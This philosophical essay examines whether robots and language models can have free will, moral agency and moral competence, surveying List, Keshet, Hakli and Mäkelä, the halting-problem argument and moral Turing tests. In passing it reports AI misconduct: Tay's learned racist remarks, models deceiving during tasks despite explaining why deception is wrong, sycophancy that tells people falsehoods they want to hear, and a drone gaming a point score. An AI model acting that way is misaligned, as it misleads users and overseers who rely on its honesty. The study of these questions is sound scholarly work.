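Computer programs are usually deterministic, so the complete state of the machine at one moment fixes what it does next. List argues that the machine can still have alternatives, because whether a system is deterministic depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the medicine robot reaches a fork with a full battery and an order to go to the hospital. That description fits many exact states of its memory, some of which lead the program to turn left and others right. Knowing the exact state would rule out one turn, but knowing only the position, battery and goal leaves both open. List holds that free will concerns possibilities at this coarser level, because people explain what agents do at that level.

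A sceptic might object that a coin toss is open in the same way, since "she tossed the coin" fits many exact throws, and coins do not choose. List can reply that a coin is not an intentional agent, so heads and tails are not options for it. The sceptic might still say that the robot's turn only looks open because the description leaves something out. But the same may be true of human choices, since brains may also be deterministic. This comparison shows that machines are no worse off than people, but not that either has alternatives in a sense that would satisfy the sceptic.

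List also denies that a free agent must be unpredictable. His friends know he will order a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants because he always does, but he still chooses it. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino come closer to the opposite view. They hold that a robot is responsible when it selects among several actions and humans have not deterministically programmed the choice, as when it has learned from experience how to behave. Their main example, the Microsoft chatbot Tay, counts against this. Tay learned from Twitter users to make racist remarks that its programmers had not foreseen, but Alaieri and Vellino call it blameless because it had no intention to offend.

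On programming, List again follows Dennett, who points out that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts don't rule out free will in a person, they don't rule it out in a machine either. List also doesn't require an agent to have controlled everything that shaped its character, since no human has done that.

List gives a similar answer to the objection that AI systems only act when someone prompts them. He compares a system between prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant but not absent. Agency and free will in his sense are not enough to make a machine responsible. He thinks great apes probably have free will but lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

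### Keshet's argument against language models

Keshet uses "free will" for something more demanding and argues that language models do not have it. His argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. An agent can bear commitments only if it has intrinsic intentionality and can attribute its actions to itself.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
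4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot attribute actions to themselves.

He concludes that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility, and that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

The first premise rests on the difference between deliberate action and involuntary movement. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action, which he can later defend or admit was wrong, whereas someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has not committed himself to anything.

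The second premise depends on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality. A state has *intrinsic* intentionality if it is about something without anyone having to interpret it. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A state has *derived* intentionality if it is about something only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature in this sense. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a commitment adds self-attributed action. A person who promises to visit a friend understands the visit as something she has undertaken to do, and can later recognise if she has failed to do it.

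The third premise treats free will as acting for reasons and owning one's actions. Keshet does not require indeterminism for free will, so he and List agree that a random machine would be no freer than a predictable one.

### Why sampling is not choosing

To defend the fourth premise, Keshet looks at how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. If a token's score is *z*, its probability is exp(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression for all tokens. Lowering *T*, the temperature, makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and raising it evens out the probabilities. A program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

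Suppose the text so far is "The robot saw the injured Marine and decided to", and only four words can come next. With invented numbers, the probabilities might be:

| Next word | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | Random number that selects it at *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 68% | 50% | 38% | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| call | 25% | 30% | 29% | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| continue | 6% | 15% | 21% | 0.80 to 0.95 |
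| wait | 1% | 5% | 12% | 0.95 to 1.00 |

At a temperature of 1, a random number of 0.31 produces "stop" and 0.87 produces "continue". The Marine's injury and everything the model has computed about it are the same in both runs. Only the random number differs, and it has nothing to do with the Marine. A medic who rolled a die to decide whether to stop would have chosen to roll it, but the model doesn't choose to have its output picked at random.

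There are other ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest word, here "stop". Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* likeliest words, so with *k* = 2 the robot could never select "continue". Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of words whose combined probability passes a threshold, and a 90 per cent threshold would exclude only "wait". People set these options from outside the model.

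Keshet is right that the variation between runs is not choice. List could agree, because if a random number settles whether the robot stops, the robot's goals do not control whether it stops. But whether the model chose "stop" is still an open question under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. If anything in the model amounts to weighing the Marine's injury against the delivery, it happens before any draw, while the model computes that "stop" is much more likely than "continue".

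A single random draw of a token often makes little difference to what an agent does. A coding agent might write "I'll run the tests" one time and "Tests first" another, and run the tests both times. When many different draws lead to the same action, the draws don't explain the action. On List's account, this is a reason to look for a more stable cause, such as a goal.

Keshet extends his argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several answers before settling on one. He says that these models still produce tokens by statistical patterns, and that the selection usually depends on likelihood, consistency or an external score. This accurately describes a system that generates ten answers and returns the most common one. It is less convincing as a general argument, because describing the small steps doesn't show what they achieve together. A person's deliberation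 also consists of small steps, none of which is itself an act of weighing reasons.

Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting the next token of human text and that sampling plays no part until they are in use. But *Artificial Persons* notes that developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs. A model trained this way has learned from the results of what it did as well as from what people wrote. This doesn't prove that its states mean anything to it, but Keshet can't conclude that they mean nothing to it on the grounds that it learned only to continue text.

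### Where List and Keshet disagree

List could accept Keshet's first premise, since he also thinks responsibility requires more than the ability to choose. Their disagreement over the third is largely about what "free will" means. Their substantive disagreement is over the fourth premise, particularly its claim that language models have no intrinsic intentionality. List thinks that if people cannot adequately explain a system without attributing beliefs and goals to it, that is good evidence that it really has them. Keshet replies that the intentional stance only helps people predict a system, and that treating it *as if* it had beliefs doesn't make the beliefs meaningful for the system itself.

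Keshet uses "intrinsic" to mean both that a state does not depend on outside interpretation and that it has meaning for the subject who has it. If independence is enough, List can accept the second premise and deny the fourth, because he thinks a machine's beliefs are real whether or not anyone interprets them. If meaning for the subject requires some sort of experience, List would reject the second premise instead, since he separates agency from consciousness. Keshet says he is neutral about what intentionality is, so it is difficult to know what evidence would show that a machine had the intrinsic kind.

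He relies instead on two older arguments. John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. To people outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker, but Searle does not understand a word. He concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) opens with a passage in which Searle grants that people are machines and that an artefact with a suitable nervous system could think. He denies only that running the right program would be enough by itself.

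Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. They reply to Searle that he is only one component of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Functionalists can say that the system he would then be running is still distinct from him. Neither side has a neutral way to settle this, so Searle's room does little to help Keshet persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with him.

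Keshet replies to functionalism that having the same inputs and outputs as a person does not make a system's states meaningful for it. This reply is incomplete, because most functionalists would agree. They care about how the states are organised between input and output. A medicine robot that only looked up its responses in a table, like the one Misselhorn's account rules out, would fail their test too.

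The second argument is Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. A person who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could go from one definition to the next forever without learning what any word meant. Keshet thinks a model trained on text is in this position, because it represents tokens only by their relations to other tokens. He adds that models with cameras and microphones often rely on patterns in text instead of the input from these sensors.

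This argument applies better to a chatbot than to a robot. The medicine robot's state for "injured person" could depend on a camera image of the Marine and cause the wheels to stop. The robot's contact with the world might be poor, but it wouldn't consist only of words. Keshet's evidence about neglected images shows that some models are badly grounded, a fault engineers can reduce.

Evidence also suggests that language models can learn more from text alone than how words relate to each other. List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that the internal states of language models represent where places are and when events happened. These representations stayed much the same when the prompt was reworded, and some individual neurons encoded coordinates in space or time. List also cites Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a model trained only to predict text could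 develop beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They consider whether models actually have beliefs to be largely an empirical question.

Such findings count against the idea that a model contains nothing but word statistics. They do not establish belief, since researchers can also read the temperature from a thermometer, which has no beliefs. A stronger test is to alter the representation and see whether the model's answers and plans change accordingly, which is again List's test for control. If they do, the representation guides the model. Keshet could still say that it means nothing *to the model*, but he would then need to explain what is missing.

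Keshet's argument about self-attributed action is stronger. A model may state that people ought to keep their promises and, in another conversation, justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but someone can remind them of what they said and ask them to account for it. An agent with a lasting memory could keep a record of its undertakings and change its plans to honour them, which would be a step towards commitment. *Artificial Persons* similarly argues that the capacities needed for personhood have to persist over time. It doubts that present agents have them but suggests that people might deliberately build systems that do. Keshet's argument is therefore reasonable when applied to many current systems but weak as a case against all possible ones.

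### The argument from engineering

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä note that philosophers who argue against robot responsibility tend to name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that the next generation will have it. They therefore suppose, for the sake of argument, that a robot has consciousness, emotions, beliefs about its own beliefs, and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

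One argument about autonomy starts from a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires a team to brainwash her in secret. Beth wakes up with Ann's values. She works all day, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

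Mele calls a value compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it or even weaken it much, and did not arrange to be in that position. He allows that a being could have compelled values from the start, for example if a devil created it with them. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this creature. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, and its engineers supply one that it cannot discard. Since the robot did not acquire that objective autonomously, it isn't responsible for actions that stem from it.

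Alaieri and Vellino think that a robot becomes a better candidate for responsibility when it learns from its mistakes. In Hakli and Mäkelä's view, learning does not help. A robot that learns by reinforcement needs a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and this rule determines what the robot learns. Hakli and Mäkelä would therefore reply that the robot's engineers decided what counts as a mistake.

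Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis, and becomes a peace activist. He was able to give up the values his father gave him, and Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do the same. They first presented the argument as support for a common intuition about robots. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), concludes outright that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

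### Manipulation, design and upbringing

Beth's case only partly matches a robot's, because she had values of her own and lost them, while a robot had none before its engineers gave it some. In a closer case of Mele's, Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of a deterministic universe, assembles a human zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Ernie deliberates and controls himself as well as anyone, and he does it. Derk Pereboom describes a similar man, Plum, whom neuroscientists program at the start of his life to reason selfishly, so that he eventually decides to commit a murder.

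Gudmunsen sorts the responses to such cases into two groups. Those who give a "soft-line" reply accept that the person is not responsible and look for something in his history that sets him apart from ordinary people. Those who give a "hard-line" reply hold that he is responsible. Harry Frankfurt took the hard line in every case because he thought responsibility depends on what a person is like, not on how he came to be that way. John Martin Fischer excuses an adult whose mind scientists take over, but not Plum, because Plum's way of reasoning has been his own from the beginning.

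Mele thinks that compatibilists, who believe free will is possible in a deterministic world, should count Ernie as free and responsible too. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's theory. Ernie and the devil's creature both owe their values to a designer, but the creature can never shed its values, while nothing in Ernie's story implies that he can't shed his. If that explains the difference, then a robot's inability to revise its aims is what undermines its autonomy. Being engineered would matter only if engineered aims could never be revised.

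Hakli and Mäkelä think that some of a robot's values are always compelled, because every robot needs a basic objective. But people have built-in drives too. Nobody chooses to find pain unpleasant or sugar attractive, and few could stop. These drives came from evolution rather than an engineer, but that difference does not help Hakli and Mäkelä, who say that a compelled value need not come from an agent. If having one drive that they cannot get rid of removed people's responsibility for everything that grew out of it, they would hardly be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people learn to overrule their drives, as when someone fasts, but they have already granted that robots can reflect on their values.

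Engineers often use the reward function only during training, and the finished system then runs without it, so it is also not quite the fixed desire that they describe. What the system aims at afterwards depends on what training produced, which may not match the reward. The engineers still had enormous influence, but it was more like a strict upbringing than a command the robot can never disobey.

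Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the comparison with upbringing. They say outside influences do not undermine autonomy as such, but the kind of influence matters. Gudmunsen objects that this doesn't answer the critics, because Fischer and Frankfurt would agree and still see no relevant difference between a designed agent and an ordinary human, so Hakli and Mäkelä need to say what the difference is.

Gudmunsen proposes that a person or machine is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of it, meaning the cause that most strongly and reliably explains it. The engineers' decision to build a delivery robot explains its deliveries in almost any circumstances, so that decision is the causal source. Parents influence their children a great deal, but a typical adult's own reasoning explains most of what she does better than her parents' choices do. Someone indoctrinated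 by a cult from birth might be an exception. Gudmunsen accepts that some designed systems could meet this condition if their designers took care not to be the source of what the systems do, and he thinks the most promising way is to let artificial agents evolve.

This gives a sensible result for upbringing, but it makes autonomy depend on whether the outside cause was an agent. Mele imagines a version of Beth's story in which a strange electrical field happens to give her Ann's values. In both versions something replaced her values without her having any say, so it is hard to see why she should be more autonomous after passing through the field than after the dean's team changed her. The dean has wronged her and the field hasn't, but that difference affects how we should judge the dean, not how autonomous she is.

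Courtenage also compares design to covert manipulation, and distinguishes limiting someone's options from controlling how they choose. Suppose one man secretly blocks every course of action open to another except those that would harm a third. The second man may still be responsible for the harm if he chose it because he wanted to. But if the first man instead manipulates the second man's desires so that he cannot conceive of doing anything else, the second man is not responsible. Designers do both to machines, since they limit what a machine can do and give it the beliefs and desires by which it selects an action.

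Courtenage makes an exception for "weak" design, in which the designers specify a system so abstractly that it has real freedom in forming its aims. This exception makes the argument from engineering a matter of degree, as does the comparison with upbringing. A medicine robot with a fixed delivery goal would have too little freedom by any reasonable standard. A robot that could come to doubt its errands, as the soldier's son came to doubt his wars, might have enough. But an army would have little reason to buy such a robot, since, as Courtenage points out, people design machines to be sure of getting what they want from them.

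## Responding to moral reasons

A robot that never doubts its errand might still stop for the Marine. Whether this counts towards moral agency depends on why it stopped, because a moral agent must act for moral reasons, not just in line with them. Kant illustrated the difference with a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price. Honesty is a moral reason to do that, but this shopkeeper does it because cheating would be bad for business.

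Suppose two medicine robots reach the Marine and both stop. The first has orders to recover lost equipment, and it stops because he is carrying a radio. The second stops because its software has classified him as badly hurt and gives great weight to saving lives. A bystander couldn't tell them apart on this road, but they would behave differently on others:

| What is on the road | First robot | Second robot |
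|---|---|---|
| An injured Marine with a radio | Stops | Stops |
| An injured civilian without a radio | Drives on | Stops |
| A radio that someone has dropped | Stops | Drives on |
| An injured Marine with a radio, already in a medic's care | Stops | Drives on |

The first robot's stop is in line with the reason to save the Marine's life, but that reason has nothing to do with why it stops. The second robot is a much better candidate for acting for that reason, but its behavior doesn't prove that it does, because a robot that looked up its responses in a table could behave the same way.

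It is less clear whether the robot needs a concept of right and wrong. Semler thinks it does. In her example, an agent believes that helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right, so it acts for a moral reason when it helps. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly requires less. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, even though Huck believes he ought to turn him in. Arpaly gives Huck moral credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes protecting him right. On her view, a robot could stop for a moral reason without thinking about rightness, as long as it responded to the injury in the right way.

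### Noticing, weighing and adjusting

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. An agent must notice the features of a situation that matter morally, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decision because of them.

Someone can have one of these abilities without another. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will hurt nobody. If he sees that the injury is morally relevant but doesn't count it against the short way, he has the first ability without the second. Someone who knows that pain counts against an action but can't recognize pain in people's faces has the second without the first. Semler's example of the third ability is a person dividing money between two others, who would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other.

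The abilities to recognize a moral reason, weigh it and act on it could each fail in a different component of a robot. If a delivery robot's camera cannot distinguish a wounded man from a sandbag, its planner has no moral reason to weigh. The planner might instead receive the label "injured person" but use it only to steer around the man. Or the planner might rank stopping above continuing, while a lower-level controller blocks every change of route until the delivery is complete.

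No human responds to every moral reason, so the standard can't require perfection. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential theory of responsibility requires an agent to recognise reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, and to be able to act on a good reason in at least some circumstances. This allows for weak-willed people, who often see what they should do but don't do it. A robot that brakes for casualties but would ignore a lost child, a promise or a grave in its path responds to only one moral reason, which is far from responding to moral reasons in general.

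Language models recognise a broader range of moral reasons but act on them less reliably. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. A model that can explain why deception is wrong may still deceive someone during a task. Some philosophers also think that an agent must feel moved by its reasons, which would require consciousness.

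### Understanding why an act is wrong

A recruit might learn from a reliable sergeant that it is wrong to leave casualties behind, and obey, without understanding why. The philosopher Alison Hills proposes six abilities that someone needs in order to understand why a moral claim is true. Take the claim that it is wrong to leave the Marine, and suppose the explanation is that he may die without help while the hospital can wait an hour for the medicine. Someone who understands this can:

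1. follow another person's explanation of why leaving him is wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude from the facts about the Marine and the hospital that leaving him is wrong;
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, such as a badly burned civilian and a delivery of blankets;
5. give the right explanation when told that leaving the Marine is wrong;
6. give the right explanation when told that leaving the civilian is wrong.

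The fourth and sixth abilities are the hardest to fake because they involve new cases. The recruit who is relying only on what the sergeant said may not know what to do if the truck carries the only antidote for a poisoned child.

Semler argues that none of the six requires consciousness. She also warns against setting the standard too high. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor require an integrated and embodied grasp of moral life, but most people have conflicting moral intuitions and would struggle to give a coherent account of them.

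Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), objects that Hills's list is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to it. For example, a person who has been evicted may see at once what is wrong with a landlord's letter that seems harmless to others. A robot that has never been harmed would lack this important source of moral knowledge, but it need not be the only one, since people also learn about wrongs they have never suffered by listening to those who have.

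### The argument that morality has no rulebook

In 2015 Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, three philosophers writing about autonomous weapons, argued that no machine could make moral judgements at all. As Semler summarises it, they hold that nobody can codify morality and so nobody can program moral deliberation. The argument has two premises:

1. No list of rules can replace moral judgement.
2. A machine can only follow the rules in its program.

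If both are true, a machine cannot judge morally.

Philosophers who agree on little else support the first premise. John Stuart Mill wrote that every rule of conduct has exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that a person whose duties conflict has to study the situation and form a considered opinion about which duty is stronger. The rule "stop for casualties" also needs exceptions, such as for casualties who already have a medic, for ambushes, and for deliveries that are more urgent than the injury. Deciding what counts as "more urgent" is itself a moral judgement.

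The second premise is true of an old-fashioned program in which engineers wrote down what to do about casualties, but it is misleading about a neural network that has learned from examples. The network's program contains exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none about casualties. Semler similarly replies that a machine need not deliberate by following a moral rulebook.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that a network is still a rulebook of a sort, because someone could print out its billions of numbers and do the arithmetic by hand. But then the first premise has to mean that no finite procedure, however long and unreadable, could match human moral judgement. Mill's and Ross's observations show only that people can't write down a usable set of moral principles that makes judgement unnecessary. Defending the stronger premise would require showing that human brains do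 something no computation could reproduce, and the difficulty of writing rules is no evidence of that.

### Learning from examples

Some critics think that learning does not help machines respond to moral reasons. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) argue that practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, consists neither in following rules nor in generalising from cases, so a machine that generalises from many cases is no closer to having it than one that follows rules. Their argument depends heavily on defining practical wisdom as a power that nobody could restate as a set of responses to specified stimuli. By that definition, machines lack practical wisdom, but it is also much less obvious that good people have it.

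Another worry comes from Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite set of examples fits many different rules. If every casualty in a robot's training pictures wears a uniform, the robot may learn to stop for injured soldiers and drive past injured farmers. Children avoid many such mistakes because they share a way of life with their teachers, so they find it natural to extend the examples in the same way. This is a good reason to expect strange errors from machines, but it doesn't show that the errors can't be fixed, since engineers can add injured farmers to the training data and test the robot on injured children. In a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Stenseke recommends building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

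Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, accepts that a machine could have an ethics of its own but denies that training on human approval is enough. Lu requires three capacities: to work out which moral principles to follow, to intend to do right by those principles, and to revise them when they conflict. In Lu's view, a military drone that learns to spare medics because it loses points for killing them has found a better way to earn points without revising any principles.

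Lu illustrates the contrast with two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with formulas that people had designed. Observers did not credit it with insight into chess. AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. Professionals began to study and adopt AlphaGo's moves. Lu thinks that a machine whose moral judgements were similarly new and instructive would be better explained as having a morality of its own than as conforming to ours.

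One weakness of the comparison is that Go has a final score and morality does not. When AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder and won, everyone could see that they had missed something. If a machine produced a surprising moral principle, no score would show whether it was right. People would have to examine the machine's arguments, and they might reject a real insight or accept an appealing mistake. Lu's first requirement is also demanding, since most people inherit their moral principles.

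Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would apply even to a machine that always gave the right answer. They imagine a racist who joins the army because a just war will let him kill people of a group he hates. He obeys the laws of war, but most of us would not want him there. They think a machine is objectionable on related grounds, because it cannot act for the right reasons either. But the racist is disturbing partly because of his hatred and partly because of what he might do to a prisoner when nobody was watching, and a machine need not share either feature. Their claim that a machine can't act for the right reasons depends on the premise that it has nothing like the attitudes involved in taking something as a reason, which List and Keshet dispute.

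### The argument from the halting problem

A more technical argument from 2024 is that machines cannot be moral agents because of Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

Suppose a program *H* could determine whether any given program stops on any given input. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. *D* runs forever if *H*'s output is "stops", and stops if the output is "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, *H*'s output about *D* is therefore wrong, so no program can do what *H* is supposed to do.

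According to this argument, a machine that reasons morally about the Marine is running a program, and no general method can determine in advance whether a program will finish. The machine might therefore deliberate forever. The conclusion is that an agent that cannot be sure of reaching a decision is not a moral agent.

But Turing's theorem doesn't imply that any particular machine is at risk of running forever. It rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will stop, but programmers routinely write programs that are certain to stop. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and its operator can limit the number of tokens. The medicine robot needs a deadline anyway because the Marine is bleeding, so an engineer can give it ten seconds to deliberate and have it take the best option it has found by then.

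The theorem also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, running it for that long would show whether it ever stops, but 2ⁿ is far too many steps to run in practice.

The argument would also exclude humans if human reasoning is a kind of computation. Seo and Thorson claim in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* that humans and non-quantum AI both satisfy the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any physical process that computes something. If they are right, Turing's theorem limits medics as much as robots. Anyone who disagrees needs to show that people reason in a way that no computer can, and the halting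 problem doesn't show this. In any case, people can't guarantee that they will reach a decision. A medic may agonise until it is too late, and if we criticise the delay, we do so because the medic is a moral agent.

Turing's result implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever take a given forbidden action, because a program could be written to take that action if and only if some other computation stops. Engineers who want guarantees therefore have to restrict themselves to designs they can check.

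Limited time and computing power are a more serious obstacle to moral deliberation, and Stenseke examines how they constrain it. A robot with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. At a billion plans per second, it would need more than three thousand years to compare them all. People can't compare that many plans either, so they rely on habits, rules of thumb and attention to whatever seems most important. A machine can use similar shortcuts, but it is hard to tell whether they pick out what matters.

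### Moral Turing tests

Colin Allen and colleagues suggested a moral version of Turing's conversation test, in which people compare a machine's moral judgements with a human's. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried a modified form of it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate written evaluations of transgressions, some by people and some by GPT-4. The participants did not know at first that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human ones on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

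The participants then had to say which evaluations came from the computer, and they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed this part of the test. They may have recognized its evaluations because they were too well written. Half of the transgressions directly harmed a person and half broke social conventions, and GPT-4's advantage was greater for the harms. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, and that a harder test could use more complex topics or compare the model with people trained in ethics.

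In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues made such a comparison using dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. They asked Americans to rate his advice and that of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This result is stronger than the first because Appiah is an expert and was answering real letters. But the raters were members of the public, and a newspaper column also has to entertain its readers and fit on a page. The study measured which advice people preferred, and people may prefer advice for its tone or thoroughness.

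Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, though they established early on that ordinary readers would not find a language model's moral writing inferior to a person's.

### Performance and competence

These results led some researchers to credit language models with moral expertise. In 2026 Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, objected in *Nature* that good advice is not enough. They distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, said in UAB Reporter (2026) that "You can perform well but not understand." The first robot that stopped for the Marine performed well, but its search for radios had nothing to do with moral competence.

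Competence in this sense is close to responsiveness to moral reasons but, like competence in Scheutz's sense, falls short of moral agency. Haas and colleagues think it matters in practice because it would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well in untested situations. A hospital using a model to allocate organs for transplant would want such evidence.

They see three obstacles to measuring it. The first is the *facsimile problem*. Models have been trained on most of the moral problems that people have written down, along with the commentary, so a good answer may only imitate someone else's reasoning. The second is *moral multidimensionality*. Many considerations affect a moral question at once, and a model has to separate them from details that don't matter. The third is *pluralism*. Moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, which makes it hard for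 a tester to say which answer is correct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes this third obstacle differently, as the ability of one model to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable standpoint. That makes it hard to say which answer is the model's.

Each obstacle suggests a kind of test. Haas and colleagues propose testing for imitation with new, deliberately awkward cases that are unlikely to appear in training data. One involves artificial insemination and a very confusing set of family relationships. A model that relied on surface resemblance might condemn it as incest, though nobody in the case has had sex with a relative.

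To test for multidimensionality, they would change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when the party is mentioned, but not when the lie is moved to a Tuesday. They would also vary the wording and format of the questions, because models can be brittle. In one earlier experiment, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list. For pluralism, they suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures, since no test question can settle which culture's standards to use.

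May does not think that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

### What later evaluations found

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, but only 33 (48 per cent) asked for justifications. Fifty-two compared the models' answers with a reference, such as the majority view of a group of people. Only ten assessed whether an answer was reasonable even if it differed from the reference, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Nearly all used fixed sets of cases, which later models may have seen in training. Most tests highlight the morally relevant features instead of hiding them among irrelevant ones, which *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also criticises.

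Asking for a justification is an improvement only if someone checks that it supports the verdict. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, reports that they seldom do. They usually check that a justification is consistent and contains no invented facts, or ask people how good it seems. The paper also presents a small benchmark that tests whether models can apply a given moral principle step by step. Twelve leading models initially scored low, but follow-up experiments traced much of the shortfall to the required output format and the framing of the task, so low scores can be as misleading about competence as high ones.

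*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on their ability to pick out morally relevant features and reached an optimistic assessment, contrary to some earlier work. This result doesn't directly contradict May, because picking out relevant features is only the first of Semler's three abilities, and a model can have it without giving those features the right weight or acting on them.

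### Why approval is weak evidence

Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This teaches a model to give answers that raters approve of, which are often but not always right. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes one result, sycophancy, in which models tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. A moral Turing test that asks people which answers they prefer therefore rewards much the same thing as this training.

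Suppose one model answers on the basis of moral reasons, and another has only learned what people like to read. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how probable each makes it. If both models give the approved answer to 95 per cent of ordinary dilemmas, the ratio for each approved answer is 0.95 divided by 0.95, or 1, so even a thousand approved answers would not help an observer tell which model she was dealing with.

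She would learn much more from cases where the right answer is unpopular. If the first model gives the right answer to 80 per cent of these and the second to 20 per cent, each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first by four, and three independent ones multiply them by 64. But people often disagree about the right answer to such cases. The tests that change one irrelevant detail at a time help here, because even people who disagree about the verdict almost all agree that it shouldn't depend on the day of the week. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes to measure moral competence by structural conditions instead of by agreement with people.

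A model's explanation of its verdict may be weaker evidence than it seems, because training can make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell good moral reasoning from rhetoric that justifies a verdict after the fact. Researchers can trace some causal links between the internal states of smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the considerations that matter. The paper therefore proposes challenging each step of a model's argument with critical questions, on the theory that imitated reasoning will fail to answer them.

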